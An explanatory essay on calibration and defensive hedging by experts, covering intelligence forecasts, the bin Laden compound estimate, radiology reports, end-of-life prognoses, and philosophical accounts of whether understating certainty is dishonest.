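Tetlock and Mellers doubt that even the "harder" questions were hard. More than half of the forecasts received perfect or nearly perfect scores, and 96% concerned events less than a year away. The experts also rated difficulty after the events, when hindsight could influence them. For example, if Chinese and Japanese forces did not have a fatal clash by a certain date, predicting that may look easy afterwards, even though one nervous junior officer could have started one. On easy questions, people are nearly always right and so have little room to be overconfident.

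Mandel and Barnes addressed this doubt in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which examined 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. They could code 2,013 of them, all expressed in words, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. They found no evidence that the forecasts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this research and added new analyses. Analysts were underconfident whether or not they had assigned numbers to their forecasts. But the forecasts were substantially less accurate if readers relied on their own interpretations of the words, so ministers who never saw the numbers probably got less from the reports than the scores suggest. Because all this work concerns intelligence for the Canadian government, it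 is strong evidence that Canadian reports were too cautious, but weaker evidence that intelligence reports generally are.

### Officials who were far too sure

A much larger study found the opposite bias. Jeffrey Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. While attending advanced courses at four military colleges, each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

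When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time, or 57% counting only numerical answers. The officials who had to answer in words from the American intelligence scale were also overconfident.

| What officials said about a statement | How often it was true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

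Even when officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge. But Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgment.

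Officials were also too ready to believe what a question suggested. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two probabilities in such a pair should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they averaged 110%.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated the officials' overconfidence. The questions were chosen for their relevance to officials' work, and a review by Juslin and colleagues found that people are more overconfident on questions picked by experimenters than on questions drawn at random. But the difference was about eight percentage points, far too small to explain a gap of more than thirty.

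The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Friedman gave a random group an explanation, readable in about two minutes, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not receive it, and almost all of the improvement came from expressing less certainty.

### How hunches and reports can err in opposite directions

The two studies covered different people doing different work. The Canadian analysts were specialists writing about their own regions. They had time to consult colleagues, and a manager reviewed each forecast. The officials in Friedman's study answered questions on many subjects within minutes, and no minister was going to act on their answers. The officials also had to give a probability for every statement, whereas an analyst could write "might" instead.

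Suppose an analyst at first thinks each of a set of claims is 95% likely, though only 80% of such claims turn out to be true. She checks her sources and drops the weakest claims, and 90% of the rest are true. Her manager, who will have to defend the report, then insists on calling them "probable", which in their office means 75%. Her first impressions were overconfident by 15 percentage points, and the finished report is underconfident by the same amount.

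Friedman similarly suggests that an organization may check its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect for it. But he warns that group discussion can make biases worse, especially among people who already agree, so review does not guarantee caution.

Smaller American studies that he summarizes had widely varying results. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence community's most authoritative reports. The early judgments were quite overconfident, but later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence in some areas, underconfidence in others and poor calibration overall. These were professional forecasts too, so professional review does not always lead to underconfidence.

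Officials need to know where a probability came from before deciding which way to adjust it. Friedman recommends that when they feel 90% sure of something, they should treat the chance as closer to 60%, and that they should apply the same correction to what others tell them. That is sensible for a colleague's quick guess, but it would make the forecasts in the Canadian reports worse, because those needed to move away from 50%.

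Mandel and Barnes call underconfidence "the lesser of two evils", partly because underconfident analysts are better than they realize at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. They also stress that underconfidence is largely correctable. But the same formula can correct overconfidence by moving forecasts towards 50%, and Friedman's officials also had knowledge that a correction could recover. Either correction requires someone to keep a record and apply it. The Canadian policymakers could not do this themselves because the finished reports contained no numbers.

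### From Iraq's weapons to bin Laden's compound

In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The tubes were for conventional rockets. Intelligence agencies had already been blamed for missing the September 11 attacks, and after this error they were blamed for overstating a threat.

It was still on some officials' minds nine years later, when the CIA had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, draw on published accounts of a March 2011 meeting with President Obama. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Most people put it at about 80%, some as low as 30% or 40%, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, at 60%. Michael Vickers, a senior Pentagon official,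 gave a similar spread of 40%, 60% and 95% in an interview that July, according to a transcript at the National Security Archive.

Morell attributed the differences to past experience rather than different information. Taking part in the Iraq debate had made him wary of drawing large conclusions from partial evidence. According to Reason's *Osama Bin Laden Raid Launched Amidst Debate, Thin Evidence*, he told the journalist Mark Bowden that the case for Iraq's weapons had been "much stronger" than the case for bin Laden's presence in the compound.

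Judging by this account, Morell seems to have said what he believed rather than hedged defensively. Iraq had made him more skeptical. Bin Laden was in the compound, but one outcome can't show whether 60% was too low. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that his skepticism could have been either an undue reaction to an unrelated case or a useful check on overconfidence.

There are stronger hints of fear elsewhere. Kompas (2011) reported that the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, often ended meetings by asking everyone how sure they were. People who had been present for operations that went wrong tended to be less sure. Less than two years earlier, a supposed informant had blown himself up at a base in Afghanistan and killed seven CIA employees. A senior official said everyone knew what the agency was risking if it wrongly told the president that it had found bin Laden.

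That risk was a good reason to think carefully about a raid, but it did not make bin Laden any less likely to be in the compound. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against mixing the consequences of a mistake into an estimate of likelihood. Caution lowers an estimate when a mistake would mean raiding the wrong house, and raises it when a mistake would mean missing a terrorist attack.

Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser write that he settled on odds of about 50/50, although the average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. Friedman told WUSF (2014), a Florida radio station, that Obama had in effect given most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. At least one of these came from a "red team", whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. Kay disputes in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama meant 50/50 as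 an estimate of the odds. Obama had also complained about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", which could mean he thought the numbers conveyed more knowledge than his advisers had.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the analysts should have weighed one another's credibility, given Obama a single probability, and told him separately how much it might change if he waited a month for more intelligence. The analysts could have told him, for example, that the chance was 70% and that nothing likely to arrive soon would change it much. This would have kept doubt about the evidence from lowering the probability itself and helped him decide whether to wait.

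### What the American rules can and cannot prevent

The main American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 version matches words to seven ranges of probability, including "likely" for 55–80%, "very likely" for 80–95% and "almost certain" for 95–99%. Analysts can also express low, moderate or high confidence, depending on how good the basis for the judgment is. The directive tells them not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

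Readers and analysts confuse them anyway. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, write that both groups often struggle to define "confidence" in this sense. In a talk reported in Hamilton College's *confronting the fog of war*, Friedman described the guidelines as "sort of using numbers, sort of not".

Fixed ranges make some defensive hedging harder. An analyst who writes "likely" has committed herself to more than an even chance, which she never did by writing "serious possibility". But she can still write "likely" when she privately believes the chance is 90%. If the event happens, she can say she put it above 50%, and if it doesn't, she can say she never wrote "very likely". She can also protect herself by attaching "low confidence" to a judgment she thinks is well supported.

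Vague phrases are hard to ban altogether because some have reasonable uses. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reproduces an older set of definitions from a 2007 estimate on Iraq. Analysts were to use "we cannot rule out" for unlikely events with consequences serious enough to mention, and "may be" when they had too little information to judge the likelihood. Kent had kept "possible" for much the same purpose as "may be". But an analyst who could estimate the odds and would rather not can use the same words.

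In their 2014 paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser call hedging to avoid accountability "at best a semantic trick". They argue that a range of probabilities implies a single number, so an analyst who says "between 40% and 80%" has in effect said 60% and should get no protection from the range. This is right for a reader who is deciding what to do and has no reason to favor one part of the range. But critics looking for someone to blame may not reason this way, and if they don't, the range still protects the analyst.

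Scoring forecasts against outcomes would be a more effective check. According to Friedman, the American intelligence community has traditionally resisted collecting such data because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, records other objections from analysts. Some said accuracy was the wrong standard, since good analysis gives policymakers understanding and options. Others said analysts who waited until they were confident would give their warnings too late. That is a fair defense of early warnings, but it doesn't justify vagueness, because an analyst can warn early and still say that the chance is only 15%.

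Directive 203 mostly governs how analysts work and write, and Mandel describes it in Policy Options as process accountability. The Canadian division had gone further by giving its probability terms single numerical values and recording a number for most forecasts, but its analysts were still underconfident. Mandel and Barnes think regular feedback on accuracy might have led them to write more boldly.

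## Medicine: hedged radiology reports and guarded prognoses

Fear of being sued for a mistake can change both what doctors do and what they say. *Defensive medicine* usually refers to what they do, such as ordering an unnecessary scan. Researchers have measured it far more thoroughly than defensive hedging.

### Tests ordered to avoid lawsuits

In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, 93% of the 824 who replied said they practiced defensive medicine. When asked about the most recent occasion, 43% described using a scan or other imaging that the patient did not need. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (2026), more than four fifths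 of the emergency doctors surveyed in Türkiye said that worry about malpractice affected their use of imaging.

These figures show how many doctors ever act defensively, not how much difference it makes. Doctors who resent lawsuits may also be quick to blame them. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied behavior instead. Under American military law, active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their dependents treated there can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. The researchers compared these groups and followed patients who had to go elsewhere when a base hospital closed. They estimated that immunity from suits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients' health. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports a larger effect on diagnostic testing, which was 22% lower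 for patients who could not sue.

Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and soldiers are healthier than most patients, so the effect could be larger or smaller outside the military.

An unneeded test can also misinform the patient. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a man's headaches come from a brain tumor, and orders a scan only so that nobody can accuse her of missing one. If she tells him, "Let's get a scan to be sure," he may well conclude that she suspects something, because doctors usually order scans when they do. She could avoid misleading him by adding that she expects the scan to be normal.

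Doctors can also mislead by saying too much. *Defensive Medicine among Obstetricians and Gynecologists in Tertiary Hospitals* asked doctors whether fear of liability led them to give patients a potentially confusing amount of information. A long list of remote dangers protects the doctor because it includes whatever goes wrong, but it can leave the patient unable to tell which danger matters.

### Why radiologists have reason to hedge

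Radiologists interpret X-rays and scans, and many never meet the patient. They send a written report to the referring doctor, who decides what to do next. The report is a legal document, and the hospital keeps the images too.

Patients who sue radiologists mostly complain of wrong or late diagnoses. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an August 2026 study in *Radiology* of 399,568 American malpractice cases that ended in a payment. Diagnostic errors were involved in 71.3% of the radiology cases, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Radiology cases were twice as likely to involve a severe outcome, and the average payment rose from $184,000 before 2010 to about $344,000 afterwards. The researchers suggest that stored images may contribute to the high payments, because an expert witness can examine the same scan years later. The witness may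 already know where the tumor was when reviewing the scan.

A database of paid claims can't show how often patients sue. Whang, Baker and colleagues (2013) found in *The causes of medical malpractice suits against radiologists in the United States* that 31% of 8,401 radiologists had faced at least one claim in their careers. Radiologists may still fear lawsuits more than they need to. Yee reports in *To avoid malpractice suits, watch what you don't say* that two radiologists said in a conference talk that their colleagues tend to overestimate the risk.

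Blame can also come from colleagues. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Defensive Dictation in Radiology* (2012), a radiologist complains that doctors hear nothing after a year of catching every urgent problem but hear at once about a missed one-millimeter nodule. He imagines being unsure whether a scan shows mild diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. If he gives a definite answer, a colleague who disagrees may give him a bad review. He says that writing "cannot rule out very mild diverticulitis" makes it "harder to pin me down", but admits that this is less useful to the doctor who ordered the scan.

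### "Cannot exclude" and "clinical correlation recommended"

Taken literally, "cannot exclude" is true of almost any disease after almost any scan. In The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016), the radiologist Saurabh Jha calls such statements partly honest and partly disingenuous. Radiologists know that referring doctors are already aware that no scan is perfect, but they write it down anyway, which hands the legal responsibility back to the referring doctor. Like the dermatologist's "cannot be ruled out", the phrase protects its writer whatever the patient turns out to have.

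When a radiologist writes that she "cannot exclude a tumor," the reader learns little, because the phrase might mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance. If she is 99% sure that a cyst is harmless, she has understated her certainty, and the phrase can alarm the patient. Like the forecasters who inflated small chances of rain, she has made a small risk seem larger.

Hedging in a radiology report can lead to extra scans. Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, cite a study by Andrew Rosenkrantz that put the likelihood of follow-up imaging at 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst". The difference is reasonable if the radiologist is less sure of the first cyst, but if she is equally sure of both, her choice of words alone may send one patient for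 another scan.

A radiologist who writes "clinical correlation recommended" is asking the referring doctor to interpret the images together with the patient's symptoms and examination. This can be useful when it is specific. If an X-ray shows a line that might be a fracture, the doctor can press on that spot to find out whether it hurts. Without such detail, the radiologist is telling the doctor to do something he would do anyway. Curtis Langlotz, who wrote a book on radiology reports, once asked Jha how he would feel if a doctor requesting a scan wrote "correlate with images".

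Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, describes a survey in which 28% of referring doctors and 26% of radiologists considered the radiologists' phrase "clinical correlation recommended" meaningless, a hedge or an attempt to shift responsibility to the referring doctor.

Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, asked 33 radiologists and 67 other doctors and medical students how much confidence 36 words and phrases conveyed. The two groups differed on ten of them, including "probable", "suggestive of" and even "normal".

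### Counting and ranking the hedges

Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, used software to search the conclusions of 642,569 reports for terms such as "likely", "could" and "versus". The reports came from 171 radiologists at one American teaching center between 2011 and 2015. At least one such term appeared in 33.8% of the conclusions.

Individual radiologists used these terms in 20% to 55% of their reports. Part of the variation came from the type of work, since the rate was 55% for chest specialists but under 30% for general radiologists. Radiologists within the same specialty also differed. Experience didn't explain the variation, at least among the 20 radiologists who read enough scans to be compared.

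To check the software, two radiologists who didn't know how it worked read samples of the reports and judged whether each author was expressing uncertainty or hedging. The software's classification matched one radiologist's in 91% of reports and the other's in 84%. The radiologists agreed with each other 84% of the time. Because the radiologists were asked about uncertainty and hedging together, their answers don't show whether an author was honestly unsure or evasive. The software's results don't show this either, since it treats "likely" the same whether the author was 70% or 99% sure.

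Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, tried to estimate how much certainty each hedge conveys. They took 42 common phrases from a set of 1,473 chest X-ray reports and had four language models compare sentences in pairs and pick the one that expressed more certainty that a finding was present. They then ranked the phrases from these results, using a rating system designed for competitive games. "Most likely" ranked highest and "less likely" lowest.

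The researchers then placed 2,066 hedged findings in this ranking by comparing full sentences, because "probably pneumonia" means something different when followed by "given patient history". They used an S-shaped curve to convert each position into a probability. Six doctors who compared 50 pairs of phrases agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average, with individual rates from 66% to 86%. Guessing would have given 50%.

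These probabilities describe what a reader might infer from a report. The researchers didn't ask the original radiologists what they believed, so we can't tell from the numbers whether they hedged defensively. But a hospital could compare such numbers with later biopsies and scans to find out whether its radiologists are underconfident, much as Mandel and Barnes did with Canadian intelligence forecasts.

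### Fear or real doubt?

Some hedging clearly comes from doubt. Pritesh Patel of the University of Chicago and his colleagues analyzed more than 44,000 reports and found that hedging was more common when the referring doctor had given no meaningful reason for the scan, according to AuntMinnie. A shadow on a lung is harder to interpret without knowing whether the patient has a fever. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2021) describes one department where radiologists became more confident in their reports after it specified what information doctors must supply when requesting a CT scan of the bone around the ear. An older study of more general requirements found no significant effect on reporting.

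Patel's result doesn't rule out fear of blame, because a radiologist who knows less about the patient is also more likely to make a mistake. The variation that Callen and colleagues found is hard to interpret too. Differences within a specialty would probably be smaller if all radiologists saw similar scans and wrote only what they believed, but some may see harder cases, and others may have learned a more cautious style from their teachers.

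Habit is probably an important reason radiologists hedge. Zafar and colleagues counted phrases expressing degrees of certainty in reports from a hospital in Karachi, before and after teaching sessions on how to use them. The number fell from about two per report to one. Nothing suggests that the risk of a lawsuit had changed, so the sessions probably changed the radiologists' writing habits rather than their fear of being sued. The study was small, with 40 to 50 reports in each round, and the later reports concerned different patients. The researchers also didn't check whether the bolder reports were right, so some radiologists may have learned to sound surer than they should.

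The most direct evidence of fear comes from *Sonographers’ perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation* (Watkin-Bennett and White, 2026), which reports interviews with six British sonographers, who carry out and report on ultrasound scans. All six said that fear of litigation affected their work, and many felt pressure to use ambiguous language. One said that without the legal risk "I would be more decisive". This is an admission of defensive hedging, but it comes from only six volunteers, none of them radiologists, who answered an advertisement for a study of litigation.

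None of these studies measures how much of the hedging in radiology reports comes from fear of lawsuits. To find out, researchers could repeat Frakes and Gruber's comparison, measuring hedging instead of testing. If radiologists at military hospitals hedged less about active-duty patients than about dependents with similar scans, the difference would be hard to attribute to doubt about what the scans showed.

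Lawsuits are not the only fear to consider. *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm* asked clinicians separately about fear of being sued and fear of harming a patient, because fear of doing harm might be the stronger reason for excessive testing. A radiologist may likewise mention an unlikely cancer because she is afraid of missing it, whether or not anyone would sue.

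### Radiologists' arguments over hedging

Some radiologists defend hedges as a way to explain what a scan can't show. One who replied to Jha pointed out that many gallstones are invisible on CT, so a CT report that calls a gallbladder "normal" could mislead a doctor who didn't know this. He suspected that radiologists had adopted their awkward style after getting into trouble for implying too much certainty. His gallstone example supports a specific caveat, such as "CT does not show all gallstones", better than it supports "cannot exclude".

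In *Let's trim those overgrown hedges*, the radiologist Stuart Mirvis complains about his profession's hedging but lists several legitimate reasons for it. Hedges let radiologists describe an abnormality that doesn't fit any one diagnosis and be honest about the limits of a scan. He also counts protection from lawsuits as legitimate, though it doesn't help the reader. He objects when trainees write that "a probable pneumothorax is suggested", which leaves the reader to guess whether the chance of a collapsed lung is 10% or 90%.

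Jha argues that being wrong is better than being vague, because other doctors can rule out a wrong diagnosis and consider the next one. That works only if they soon discover the mistake. When a radiologist confidently calls a cancer benign, a year may pass before anyone looks again. Mirvis himself warns that some expert radiologists express more confidence than a case justifies.

Hedging may not even protect radiologists from lawsuits. Berlin (2009), in *Pitfalls of the Vague Radiology Report*, describes seven patients whose doctors diagnosed their cancers late after vague reports. One was a 53-year-old man who had a chest X-ray before starting a job. The radiologist described a shadow in his lung as "probably an artifact, but if indicated, a repeat view is suggested". The phrase "if indicated" left the decision to a doctor whose only reason to repeat the X-ray was the shadow itself. When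 the man returned two years later, he had a tumor there. All seven patients sued and settled, this man for $1 million.

In every case, the referring doctors said they would have acted sooner if the radiologist had used stronger language. They had an interest in saying so, since lawyers and insurers held them partly responsible. Berlin also chose cases that had led to lawsuits, so these cases can't show how often a hedge prevents one. He overstates how vague the reports were when he writes that none clearly recommended another scan. One asked for a new chest X-ray in three to four months, and another advised re-examining the esophagus after treatment.

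McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, writes that hedging doesn't protect radiologists from liability, citing an article by Yale radiologist Jonathan Mezrich. But according to Health Imaging's *5 tips to minimize malpractice risks in radiology*, Mezrich also advises in that article that recommending appropriate follow-up can protect radiologists because it puts "the onus back on the referring clinician". Both claims can be true if clear recommendations protect radiologists but vague warnings don't.

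In an analysis of 1,165 American suits against radiologists, reported in Becker's ASC's *Diagnostic errors drive 83% of this specialty’s malpractice claims*, 82.9% were about missed, delayed or incorrect readings, and only 5.9% were mainly about communication. These figures don't establish that being unclear is legally safer than being wrong, because the late diagnoses that Berlin blames on vague wording could easily fall into the larger category.

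In Applied Radiology's *The Radiology Report*, Langlotz considers uncertainty inherent to radiology and wants reports to express it clearly, in consistent terms, rather than conceal it in ambiguous language. Both sides can accept this distinction. McCoubrie recommends explaining the doubt in the conclusion as one would to a colleague in person. For example, a radiologist could write, "I think this is a harmless cyst and would not scan it again, but about one in fifty that look like this are not."

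### Hanging crepe

A *prognosis* is a forecast of how an illness will develop. A "guarded" prognosis means that the outcome is in doubt, but the word doesn't convey the odds. Some doctors protect themselves instead by predicting the worst. Mark Siegler described this practice in *Pascal's Wager and the Hanging of Crepe* (1975). The phrase "hanging crepe" refers to the black cloth that people once hung on the door of a house in mourning.

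A doctor who "hangs crepe" gives the family of a critically ill patient the bleakest possible prognosis. If the patient dies, the doctor predicted it, and if the patient recovers, the family is grateful. Siegler compared this to Pascal's argument that believing in God is prudent because a believer loses little if God does not exist and gains everything if God does.

Doctors who practice crepe hanging give a bleaker prognosis than they believe, because they are blamed less for being too pessimistic than for being too optimistic. The resulting forecast is not necessarily underconfident. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has a 60% chance of surviving but tells the family it is 5%. Her motive is defensive, yet she claims to be nearly certain that the patient will die when she thinks the patient will probably survive. The family may agree to end treatment that they would have continued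 if they had known her real opinion.

### What doctors believe and what they tell the dying

Research on dying patients suggests that doctors' prognoses are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. In *Extent and Determinants of Error in Doctors' Prognoses in Terminally Ill Patients* (2000), Christakis and Lamont asked 343 doctors to estimate, as 468 patients entered hospice care, how long each would live. 20% of the estimates were accurate to within a third of the actual survival time, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. On average, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. Estimates tended to be less accurate when the doctor knew the patient better.

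The doctors gave these estimates to researchers, not to patients, so the errors were errors of judgment. In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (2001), Lamont and Christakis examined whether doctors would tell patients what they believed. They asked doctors how long they thought each patient would live, and then what they would tell the patient if he insisted on knowing. The doctors formed an estimate for 300 patients.

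| What the doctor would tell a patient who insisted | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| The doctor's own estimate | 37% |
| A longer survival time | 28% |
| A shorter survival time | 12% |
| No estimate | 23% |

This study is one of the few to record both what experts believe and what they intend to say. Doctors said they would give a frank answer to little more than a third of patients. When they planned to give a different survival estimate, it was usually more hopeful than their own, which fits a wish to spare the patient better than a wish to avoid blame. They would have given a shorter estimate to 12% of patients. Only in these cases might doctors have been "hanging crepe" (giving an overly bleak prognosis to protect themselves from blame), and the study didn't establish their motive. The answers were also hypothetical, and doctors may behave differently with a patient in front of them.

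The median patient lived 26 days, while doctors' median estimate was 75 days and the median figure they would have told patients was 90. Insincerity therefore added to the error, but most of it arose because doctors' own estimates were too high.

Later research shows that doctors' survival estimates can be too short as well as too long. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covers 42 studies. In those that collected estimates as a length of time, the average error ranged from 86 days too short to 93 days too long.

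### Whether patients want numbers

Doctors sometimes withhold a prognosis because they think patients would rather not know. Enzinger, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Outcomes of Prognostic Disclosure*, surveyed 590 people with advanced cancer and found that 71% wanted to know their life expectancy, but only 18% remembered a doctor telling them. Among patients willing to estimate how long they had left, the median was 12 months for those who remembered being told and 48 months for those who didn't.

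Patients who remembered a conversation were no sadder or more anxious than the others, and they didn't rate their relationship with the doctor any worse. This doesn't prove that frankness is harmless for everyone, because doctors may have chosen to be frank with patients who seemed able to cope. Some patients also didn't want frankness, and a doctor who asks first and says nothing to those who decline is not being evasive.

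Patients who want numbers may prefer a range to a single figure. For *Using Scenarios to Explain Life Expectancy in Advanced Cancer* (2013), Kiely, McCaughan and colleagues surveyed 505 people with experience of cancer, most of them women. For their own prognosis, 88% would have wanted to hear the best, worst and typical cases, while 5% preferred only the median.

An oncologist can work out a range of survival times from her estimate of the median. If the median is 12 months, about half of similar patients will live for between half and twice that time, or 6 to 24 months. About a tenth will die within 3 months, and about a tenth will live for 3 years or more. A patient who hears this knows how uncertain his doctor is and that he should not put off writing a will.

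## Is understating certainty dishonest?

A doctor who softens a prognosis out of kindness, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit and an analyst who underrates her own skill can all sound less certain than the evidence warrants. Philosophers disagree about which of them, if any, is dishonest. Some hold that understating is as bad as overstating because both give the listener a false impression. Aristotle thought both were faults but considered exaggeration worse. Others judge the speaker by her motive, and some excuse caution if it follows a publicly known rule.

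### What a weak statement implies

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how a true statement can convey something false. He argued that people in a conversation expect one another to cooperate by following certain maxims. Under the maxim of *quality*, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or have too little evidence for. Under the maxim of *quantity*, they should give as much information as the exchange requires.

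In one of Paul Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend of his lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France," which is too vague to help with the route. He assumes she is trying to help, so he concludes that she said so little because she doesn't know which town it is. If she does know, she has misled him without saying anything false.

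The dermatologist's patient reasons the same way when he reads that melanoma is "possible". He needs to know how likely it is, and "very likely" would have taken her no longer to write. He assumes she would have written that if she believed it, so he concludes that she doesn't think melanoma is very likely.

Peter van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* reaches a similar result without Grice's maxims. On this account, a speaker who makes a plain statement signals by default that she knows it to be true, and a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) supports the idea by testing which sentences sound natural. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds natural. Replacing the last clause with "indeed, I know that she did" makes the sentence odd, because the hedge has already conveyed that the speaker doesn't know.

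The dermatologist's letter is misleading because "possible" conveys much more doubt than she has. Hedging alone would not make it misleading, since nobody knows before the biopsy whether the mole is a melanoma. "This is probably a melanoma" would be both hedged and accurate.

Understating certainty can be treated as just as serious a fault as overstating it, because a doctor who is 90% sure and conveys 45% misrepresents her opinion by as much as one who is 45% sure and conveys 90%. The harm to listeners can't settle which error is worse in general, since that harm depends on how likely a danger must be before they would act on it.

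Grice's reasoning that a weak statement implies the speaker knows no more holds only if the listener expects a full answer. When a CIA officer at a dinner party says that her last posting was "somewhere in Asia", the other guests don't take her to be unsure of the country. Grice also allowed speakers to opt out openly, for instance by saying that they cannot say more. The dermatologist could write, "I would rather not say how likely this is until we have the biopsy." Her patient would then know that she was holding something back and could press her for it.

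*Educational Falsehoods* (Lepoutre, 2025) notes a common intuition that deliberately misleading someone is less bad than lying to him. One reason people give is that the misled listener drew the false conclusion himself and could have been more careful. This excuse is weak when the speaker is an expert, because a patient, for example, cannot check what his doctor implies about a mole.

Some understatements of certainty are lies. Benton and van Elswyk point out that "Jane probably left the party" can answer two different questions. If someone asks who left, the sentence is a hedged claim about Jane, but if someone asks who *probably* left, the speaker is fully committed to a claim about a probability. So if a patient asks, "What are the chances that it's cancer?" and a dermatologist who believes the chance is 90% replies, "About fifty-fifty," she has asserted something she believes to be false.

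### Aristotle on boasting and self-deprecation

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book IV, chapter 7), Aristotle places truthfulness between two vices. The boaster claims admirable qualities he lacks, or more of them than he has. The self-deprecator denies or plays down the qualities he does have. Aristotle blames both but thinks the boaster worse. He also says that the truthful person leans towards understatement, since exaggeration is tiresome.

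Many experts share this preference, and Mandel and Barnes called underconfidence the "lesser of two evils" in intelligence work. One reason for it comes from van Elswyk's argument in *Hedged testimony* that a plain statement entitles a listener to believe the claim, while a hedge entitles him only to some weaker attitude. A doctor who overstates her certainty therefore invites her patient to rely on a claim when doing so may be unsafe. If she understates it, he has less to rely on but still has a reason to ask someone else.

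Understating certainty about a claim about the world may be no more modest than overstating it, because understating one claim means overstating its opposite. If a doctor privately thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient's mole is harmless, but tells him the chance of melanoma is 45%, she is also telling him there is a 55% chance that it is harmless. If he then leaves for his month abroad, he is relying on a reassurance that she exaggerated.

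Aristotle was writing about what people claim about themselves. He expressly excluded honesty in agreements and other matters of justice, which he thought belonged to a different virtue. His ranking fits an expert who is modest about her own ability better than one who understates a danger to somebody else.

Aristotle's reason for being lenient toward self-deprecators also doesn't cover defensive hedging. He thought that self-deprecators, such as Socrates, seemed more attractive in character than boasters because they spoke to avoid pomposity and not for gain. A radiologist who feigns doubt to stay out of court does gain by it. Among boasters, Aristotle thought worse of those who wanted money than of those who wanted honor, and he noticed that the former often pretended to be prophets or physicians, whose lack of skill is hard to detect. A radiologist's pretended doubt is at least as hard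 to detect. Aristotle also regarded some understatement, such as the showy plainness of Spartan dress, as disguised boasting. An expert who piles up caveats to look rigorous may be doing something similar.

### Does the motive decide?

Another view is that sincere underconfidence is only an error of judgment, while hedging to protect oneself is dishonest. The first claim seems right, since a doctor who sincerely reports a mistaken belief has not deceived anyone about what she thinks.

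Benton and van Elswyk propose that the better placed to know something a speaker presents herself as being, the more responsible she is for what she claims about it. If she says flatly that a mole is a melanoma, she must answer for it if she is wrong. If she says "I think", she has less to answer for, because she has admitted that she might not know. Their proposal suggests that self-protective hedging is wrong because the hedger takes less responsibility than her evidence warrants. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, calls deliberately vague answers of this kind "epistemic cowardice".

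That criticism depends on a disputed theory of what people do when they assert something. Benton and van Elswyk favor the view that a plain assertion presents the speaker as knowing that it is true. Some rival theories hold that assertion requires only belief, or reasonable belief. Others hold that to assert something is to commit to defending it, whether or not the speaker knows it. On that last view, a defensive hedge looks more like declining to make that commitment. The radiologist who writes "cannot exclude a tumor" sincerely means "don't hold me to this".

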